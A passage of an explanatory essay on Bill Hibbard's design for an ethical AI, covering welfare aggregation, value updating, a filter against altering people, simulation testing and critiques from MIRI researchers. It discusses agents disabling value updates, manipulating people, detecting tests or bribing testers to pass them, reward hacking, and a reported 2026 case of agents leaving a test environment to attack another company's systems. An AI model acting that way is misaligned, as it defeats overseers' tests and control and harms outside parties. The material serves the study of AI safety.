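The function f always rises, but more slowly at higher ratings, so a small improvement counts for more when it goes to someone with a low rating. Hibbard compares this to progressive taxation. He does not choose a particular f, but x(3 − x)/2 meets his requirements. With this function, a small gain for someone near 0 counts three times as much as the same gain for someone near 1. The following example, whose numbers are not his, compares the three rules for a society of three people.

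| Rule | Future A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | Future B: 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (7.11) | 0.633 | 0.567 | A |
| Minimum (7.14) | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Average of f (7.15) | 0.678 | 0.688 | B |

The compromise in Equation 7.15 works properly only if people's ratings share a common unit, which an average also needs, and a given rating means the same level of well-being for everyone. Suppose the third person is gloomy, and a more cheerful person in the same position would rate both futures 0.1 higher. Using the higher ratings adds the same amount to both averages, so A's average is still higher by the same margin. But the scores under f become 0.723 for A and 0.720 for B, so the choice switches to A.

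The function also makes the agent more cautious than the people it serves. For example, the agent might have to choose between a guaranteed future that everyone rates at 0.5 and a gamble with equal chances of a future that everyone rates at 1 and one that everyone rates at 0.05. The gamble has the higher expected rating for every person, at 0.525, but under f it scores 0.537 and the guaranteed future scores 0.625. If the ratings reflect how people weigh risks, the agent will refuse a gamble that all of them want.

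### Who counts

The acting agent's designers list the members of D before the agent begins to act. If D instead included everyone alive in whichever future the agent was evaluating, the agent could raise its score by creating large numbers of people who are easy to please. With a fixed list, it gains nothing by doing so. The unborn have no ratings of their own until someone adds them to the list, so until then they depend on how much living people care about them.

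If the agent dropped the dead from the average, it could improve its score by killing unhappy people. In future A, removing the third person would raise the average from 0.633 to 0.9. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead in the average with a rating of 0. A single dead person would then hold the minimum at 0 forever, which is another reason he rejects equation 7.14.

The rule applies to people who are dead at the time of judging. While a person is alive, their own present rating of a future in which they are dead protects them. Most people would presumably rate such a future very low, but someone who expects little from any future might not rate it much lower than the others.

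The list must eventually change, since people are born and technology may produce new kinds of beings. Hibbard suggests that the current members decide by consensus who counts as human, so a new being could join if they agreed it deserved representation. But this rule also lets members keep others out. Hibbard elsewhere cites American slavery as a warning about trusting collective judgment, and slaveholders would hardly have agreed to admit the people they enslaved.

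### Keeping up with changing values

People's values change over time. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to our old values. We would not want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. So the agent must keep relearning what people value. But, as Omohundro argued, an agent has a reason to keep its utility function from changing.

A result about agents that can rewrite themselves shows why. At each step, such an agent chooses both an action and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will use next. If policy π responds to history h with action a′ and next policy π′, its value is

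v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

The best such agent, π*, always chooses the action and policy that together have the highest expected value. By Proposition 8.1, π* will never change its policy if the environment can affect the agent only through observations, the agent has enough computing power to solve its equations exactly, and the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, then after at least one possible observation, that policy would have to lead to a better pair of action and next policy than π* does. But π* gives the best pair by definition. Since the agent keeps its policy, it also keeps its utility function.

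This stability is useful if the utility function is right, but it works against updates. Imagine an agent built in 1800 to serve the values of that time and to relearn people's values every year. It could foresee that its later versions would promote things that people in 1800 rated low, so it could score better by disabling the annual update. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and the agent's definition, and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls it "motivated value selection."

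Hibbard responds by replacing π_act with the self-modeling agent, π_self, which learns from its own past how valuable its actions turn out to be. He also designed it so that an agent could learn from experience how its results improve as its computing resources grow. An agent cannot calculate in advance exactly what it would do with more computing power, because the calculation would itself need the extra power. The MIRI interview compares π_self to DeepMind's Atari player, a program that learned to estimate the score each move would lead to without a separate model of the game.

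At time t, the agent looks back at each earlier action i and calculates a past value (equation 8.14):

pv(i, l, k) = Σ γ^(j−i) · u(hₗ, hₖ, hⱼ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)), summing over j from i to t

Here u is the three-argument utility function. Its arguments are the world model from time l, the judges from time k, and the future they judge, which is each history hⱼ that followed the action. Recent actions have had little time to produce results, and the division makes them comparable with older ones. The agent then learns a program that predicts such values from its actions and takes the action with the highest predicted value.

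For each action, Hibbard sets both l and k to i − 1, the moment just before the action. The record then contains many scores, each based on the values held at that time. He argues that the agent will learn the procedure for updating values along with everything else. Updating is no longer a separate step that conflicts with what the agent maximizes.

This probably does not remove the conflict entirely. Each score is still based on people's values at one moment, applied to everything that follows. An action that kept those values from changing could score highly, because the world would go on serving the people whose values were used. Hibbard would exclude any action that directly edits the agent's program, but he accepts that no simple filter can block indirect ways of doing so.

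### The filter, education and manipulation

Using new judges at every step brings back the danger that the agent will alter people. An action that changes people cannot raise its own score, but it could raise the scores of later actions, and Hibbard adds a filter to prevent this. The filter compares two judgments of the same events (equation 8.15):

δ(i−1, n) = pv(i, i−1, n) − pv(i, i−1, i−1)

If δ is positive, people at time n rate what happened after the action more highly than people did just before it. The events and the world model are the same in both cases, so the people must have changed. Hibbard offers designers a choice of three tests:

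- Condition 1: δ is never above 0 at any time since the action.
- Condition 2: the average of δ is not above 0.
- Condition 3: Σ (n − i + 1) · δ(i−1, n) is not above 0, which means that a straight line fitted to the differences, starting from 0 just before the action, does not slope upward.

Suppose δ is −0.2, then 0, then 0.1, because people disliked a change at first and later enjoyed it. The action fails Condition 1 because of the last value. It passes Condition 2 because the average is negative, but fails Condition 3 because −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 is positive. Under equation 8.16, an action that fails the chosen test gets a score of 0, and the agent should learn to avoid similar actions.

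The filter cannot distinguish education from manipulation. Suppose the agent opens a school. Maria would have rated the next three years at 0.6 beforehand, but after learning to read she rates the same years at 0.8. A drug that made her more easily contented could produce the same two ratings, so the filter would treat the school and the drug alike. It would allow both a school that made her more critical and propaganda that made her bitter, because both lower her ratings. A test that distinguished these cases would have to depend on how people came to change, for instance whether they chose the change knowing what it would do.

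This is a problem for Hibbard, who names education and reducing poverty as major causes of changing values and expects a good AI to provide both. The equations also include no estimate of how people would have changed if the agent had acted differently. If people become more content for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, the agent may wrongly penalize whatever it did beforehand.

The filter also scores only actions the agent has already taken. Hibbard plans a training stage in which designers force the agent to try various improvements to itself, so that it learns their effects. To learn by trial that altering people scores 0, the agent would have to alter some people or generalize correctly from milder cases.

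Proposition 8.1 does not guarantee that π_self will keep to its design. The proposition assumes exact calculation of the future, but the agent can only approximate its equations and judges actions by learning from the past. The environment can damage or alter the agent directly. The agent can also choose actions at random so that a rival with more computing power cannot predict them. Hibbard shows that the proposition would apply to an idealized agent with a similar filter built into its utility function. He claims only that removing the built-in conflict makes π_self less likely to change its own definition.

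### The politics of a shared utility function

An AI built this way has to know everyone well enough to predict how they would rate any future. Hibbard calls the design extremely intrusive and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He defends it because he thinks powerful AI will be intrusive anyway, and he would rather it served everyone's values than those of a company like Omniscience. He proposes a contract in which people consent to the AI modeling them and in return have their values counted.

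Chapter 10 describes two ways to opt out. People could refuse to talk to a surrogate agent, but the observing agent would still watch them and their values would still count. They could also refuse to let the AI model them at all, but then their only protection would be other people's compassion. Anyone who wants real privacy would have to give up their influence over a very powerful system, so signing the contract would be weak evidence of free consent.

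Those who do sign may still be outvoted. Hibbard acknowledges that the Nazis came to power in a democracy, and he relies on f to protect minorities. The function above gives them little protection. Suppose everyone in a group of 100 starts at 0.5, and a policy raises most of them to 0.6 but lowers the rest to 0. Under a plain average, the policy scores higher than no change if it lowers up to 16 people, and f only reduces that limit to 13. A more sharply curved function would protect more people, but someone has to choose it. Hibbard still trusts the general population more than written rules, which depend on the judgment of a few.

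The owners of an AI may not want equal weights at all. In equation 10.2, each person's ratings have a weight c(d), which might be proportional to the number of shares they own:

u(future) = Σ c(d) · u_d(future), where the weights add up to 1

At the extreme, one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0. Such an AI would still have a reason to watch everybody, because knowing more about other people would help it serve its owner. In the MIRI interview, Hibbard says that unequal weights might reward the people who develop AI, but also that people have a right not to lose control of their lives to a powerful AI and its wealthy owners.

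Hibbard finds no safe answer to whether there should be one such AI or many. Many systems with different owners would compete, with unpredictable results, although they might negotiate a shared utility function. A single system would have absolute power and would tempt anyone in a position to control it. It would also be hard to establish, because rival companies and countries might each build their own and neglect ethics to finish first.

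Hibbard's greatest concern is that wealthy people will buy greater intelligence and use it to become wealthier. Human IQs cluster around 100, but manufactured things such as trucks and computers vary far more widely in size, and he expects the same of minds once people can manufacture them. The most intelligent would discuss the future in languages that ordinary people could never learn, which might effectively end democracy. An AI that counted everyone's values could then replace direct democracy, if its owners agreed to weight them equally.

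The equations give them no reason to agree. In the interview, Hibbard admits that the connection between his technical chapters and the one on politics "is weak," although he has believed since 2001 that the largest risks from AI are political. He proposes public education, some form of regulation, and a duty for AI developers to represent all humanity and publish their designs and test results.

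## Testing the design in simulation, and how other researchers judged it

By the end of chapter 8, Hibbard's design has eight interlocking parts, among them the model-based utility function, the filter against altering people, and a set of routines that let the agent check whether a computer or an algorithm is reliable before using it. He doubts that anything simpler would work, but he thinks a proposal this complex is likely to contain mistakes and that nobody is likely to prove the agent will behave ethically.

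Proposition 8.1, Hibbard's result on when an agent will keep its policy, applies only to agents that solve their equations exactly. Any proof about how an AI will treat people must also rely on a model of the world, which the AI builds using limited observations, limited computing power and assumptions about which worlds are likely to begin with. At best, such a proof shows that the AI will probably behave well. Hibbard would therefore estimate the risk and try to reduce it, for example by keeping the AI from acting until the estimated error in its world model is small enough. He would also test any design that someone had proved safe, because even processor designs need testing as well as proofs, and a powerful AI would be far more complex.

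### Running an AI in a simulated world

Chapter 9 proposes a test facility, the decision support system, in which an AI design runs in a simulated world and people inspect the result afterwards. The observing agent, which reports a model of the world but does not act on it, supplies the simulation (equations 9.1 and 9.2). The simulated history h′ begins as a copy of the real history up to the present. The AI under test is a policy π′, and the system alternates between two steps:

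a′ = π′(h′), the action the AI chooses (9.3)

o′ with probability ρ′(o′ | h′a′), the simulated world's response (9.4)

The system adds each action and response to h′ and repeats the steps until an end date the designers have set. It then uses Equation 9.5 to draw a sequence of the model's internal states that fits the finished history. This sequence records what happened to the simulated people and objects.

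Because the responses are partly random, the system repeats the simulation to get a range of futures. If a design leads to disaster in 1% of futures, 100 runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and it takes about 300 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

People look at the results only when the runs are complete. Hibbard's design for viewing them draws on Vis5D, his program for exploring weather simulations in three dimensions and over time. Users could zoom in on any place, as in Google Earth, move back and forth between the present and the end date, and compare several runs side by side in a grid. Icons would mark the people and objects the system recognizes, and the system could calculate statistics on wealth, health and intelligence. Someone testing the Omniscience AI could follow one town for ten years and see whether its residents still talked to anyone other than their electronic companions.

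Hibbard presents these futures as the ones the AI would steer towards, given its model's predictions, not as forecasts. If they show a population addicted to its companions, the designers learn that something is wrong with the AI's goal, even if the simulated economy is inaccurate in many details.

The system is less suited to finding mistakes in the world model, because the simulated world runs on that model. If the model wrongly represents a drug as harmless, the AI may hand it out and the simulated patients will stay healthy. The model is also based on observations of a world whose only AIs are surrogates with roughly human ability, so it would have to predict how society responds to a much more intelligent AI without data on one.

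### Would an AI behave well just to be released?

Hibbard compares his system to oracle AI, a 2012 proposal by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for an AI that only answers questions. Both would give people information without letting the AI act in the world. But an oracle interacts with its users and could influence them, whereas an AI in Hibbard's system never interacts with a real person during the test. Hibbard reports that the philosopher David Chalmers concluded in 2010 that information will inevitably flow in both directions between a simulation and the real world. This happens in Hibbard's system too, since real observations go in at the start and a recording comes out at the end. The rule against watching early is meant to prevent the AI and people from responding to each other during the test.

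This precaution matters because the world model may include the fact that people have built a test facility, so the AI could work out that it is inside one. If its utility depended on the real world, it might use the simulation to manipulate the people watching. Hibbard therefore makes its utility depend only on the simulated world. The AI could still try to bribe a viewer by promising to serve them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favor. But if viewers see the offer only after the simulation has ended, they can no longer act on it.

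Testers may be tempted even without an offer, because they will know what a powerful AI could do for them. Hibbard compares the problem to the safety of nuclear weapons, where people may be the weakest part of the system. He wants AI testers to give this temptation prominent attention in their work, and the results to be made public.

He also claims that the AI will not use good behavior in the simulation as a way to get out. A person in a simulation would want to escape because people care about the real world, but the AI's utility concerns only the simulation. Under his equations, nothing that happens after the run can change the AI's score, so it has nothing to gain from release.

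However, the AI that the designers release needs a utility function about the real world, so it will differ from the one they tested. The two would behave alike if they had matching beliefs, but Hibbard says the tested AI may know when its simulated world will end. Suppose a forest provides a utility of 0.1 every year if the AI leaves it standing, or 0.5 once if the AI cuts it down. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving it standing forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, so the released AI would never cut it down. The tested AI would cut it down in the final year, when the choice is between 0.5 and 0.1. Designers could learn to ignore odd behavior near the end, but they would still miss any harm the design causes after the end date.

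If designers repeatedly test and change a design until its simulated futures look good, they may also end up with one whose faults they overlook, much as the acting agent may favor worlds that look good on a short tour.

### Today's models and their tests

Hibbard's argument allows for an AI that recognizes when it is being tested, and current models often can. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) assembled 746 records of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest in its family. But the researchers asked the models directly,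 so the scores do not measure how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models refuse requests more often when they mention that they may be in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered models' internal signals of test awareness. The size and direction of the effect on safety-related behavior varied from model to model. Li and colleagues point out that a model might even behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test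 so often.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and attacked another company's systems, apparently to learn how their test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems.

None of this contradicts Hibbard's deduction, but today's systems do not meet its assumptions. Hibbard assumes that designers write the AI's utility function and can make it refer only to the simulation. Developers of language models shape behavior through training, and they cannot confine any resulting goals to a simulated world. Hibbard also assumes that the tested AI has no future outside the simulation, but developers release the same model they test, and its behavior in testing partly determines whether they release it.

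The July incident concerns a third assumption, that an AI under test can affect only the simulated world. In the equations this is true by definition, because the AI's only outputs are simulated actions. But a real simulation runs on a physical computer that may have flaws. Hibbard acknowledges in chapter 8 that a real AI is part of the physical world, though the equations for his test facility leave this out.

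### Airbags before cars

In 2012, before the book appeared, Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won a prize from the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor, for the year's best paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence. When Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for MIRI in 2015, he began with an objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had compared proposing safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars." Littman argued that safety depends on context, and that the context was still far too speculative.

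Hibbard replied that people were already working hard to build AI and could anticipate some of its dangers. The first car designers knew that a car would carry people at speed and need a concentrated source of energy. Carriage accidents had shown that speed was dangerous, and everyone knew that fuel burns. Similarly, a useful AI will have to know a great deal about individual people, and people won't be able to check everything it does. Hibbard added that no single car carries all of humanity, and that society has time to notice cars' slower harms, such as pollution, but might not have time to notice the harms of a powerful AI.

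This is a good defense of anticipating dangers, but Littman objected to proposing specific mechanisms. An engineer can know that crashes injure people without knowing how fast an airbag should inflate. Hibbard's descriptions of self-delusion and of agents that alter people apply to many possible designs, as he says in the interview. His remedies are more specific because they require a utility function that designers can write down and a world model that the AI can search for particular people, and current language models come with neither.

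### Logical proof in a finite universe

Hibbard also disagreed with some of MIRI's own research, which sought safety through logical proof. He summarizes a 2013 paper in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI that takes an action only if it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. If the action is building a better AI, the first AI must prove that its successor's logic is consistent, because the successor will act on its own proofs. Anything can be proved in an inconsistent logic, including that a harmful action achieves the goal.

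Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem states that if such a theory can prove "if f is provable, then f is true," it can also prove f. A theory that could prove this conditional for every f would therefore prove even 0 = 1. As a result, the AI can vouch only for a successor whose logic is weaker than its own. This limit, called the Löbian obstacle, applies again when that successor builds the next one.

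Hibbard answers that these theorems concern theories about infinitely many numbers, which an AI in a finite universe doesn't need to choose its actions. If a theory covers finitely many objects, a computer can replace "for every x" with a list of cases and check each one. For example, take the numbers 0, 1 and 2, with sums that wrap around so that 1 + 2 = 0. To check that every number can be added to some number to make 0, the computer needs only 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1. It can settle every other statement about these numbers in the same way, so the theory cannot lead to a contradiction. Gödel's argument does not carry over in any obvious way, because a theory about finitely many objects can't express a claim about all possible proofs. Hibbard adds that he has been unable to find a version of Gödel's theorems for finite domains, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

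The lists would be impossibly long in practice, because Hibbard allows for up to 2 to the power of 10¹²⁴ possible states of the universe. His AI would have to use equations as shorthand and look for ordinary proofs, many of which it might never find. He accepts this and says that checking the equations is no different from checking any other algorithm.

But his answer also shifts the guarantee from the AI to its designers. In the original problem, each AI proves that its successor's logic is sound. Hibbard's finite theory cannot express its own consistency, so an AI using it would have to rely on its designers' assurance that an equally strong successor is sound. A consistent theory can also describe the world incorrectly.

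Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, later showed that limited resources alone do not make Löb's theorem irrelevant. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), he proved a version for proofs of limited length and applied it to two programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. If k is large enough, both programs find a proof and cooperate, though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this wrong when he first asked them.

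Critch limits the length of proofs, not the number of objects they are about, so his theorem does not refute Hibbard. His proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the infinitely many whole numbers, or an extension of it. The theorem also holds only for values of k above some threshold, and a finite universe might not have room for proofs that long. Critch's theorem does rule out the simpler argument that Löb's theorem can't matter to real machines because they have limited time and memory. If a real AI used ordinary arithmetic to reason about its own code, which would often be convenient, the theorem could still apply to it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics that avoid this obstacle by changing the rules for what an agent believes about its own beliefs.

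Hibbard's other argument against relying on logic is more persuasive: a proof that an AI's actions will help people can be no more certain than the AI's model of the world. In the MIRI interview, he said that he knew of no compelling AI system based on logical deduction, while systems that learn statistically were already succeeding. He added that a working example of a logic-based system would greatly increase his confidence that people could prove AI safe.

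### Which of Hibbard's works other researchers cite

The book seems to be seldom cited. Researchers who mention Hibbard tend to cite his 2012 papers. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing two years before the book, cite his 2012 work for the idea that an AI's goal should assign value to states of the world rather than to a reward signal.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, cites the 2012 journal version of Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* twice, but not the book. Both citations are in its discussion of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. The first is for theoretical work on avoiding wireheading, alongside the 2016 paper on value reinforcement learning by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. The second concerns rewarding an agent that plans ahead with a model for the future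 states it expects, so that designers could penalize a plan to replace its reward function before the agent carries it out. For similar ideas, the agenda cites Hibbard and another 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues, on agents that can modify their own policy and utility function.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also explains why a utility function like Hibbard's is hard to use. When an agent cannot observe its goal directly, there is always some reward function of its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. Hibbard's equation 6.9 has this form. But according to the paper, such a function is often prohibitively hard to use because it may depend on complicated connections between events far apart in time. The paper suggests more modest measures, such as capping rewards, combining several rewards, or planting weaknesses that would reveal an AI trying to cheat.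 It also called for experiments with more realistic versions of the delusion box, since most work on the problem had been theoretical.

Everitt and Hutter continued this line of research in a 2021 paper with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, using cause-and-effect diagrams to analyze how agents tamper with their rewards. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites both that paper and the 2016 agenda.
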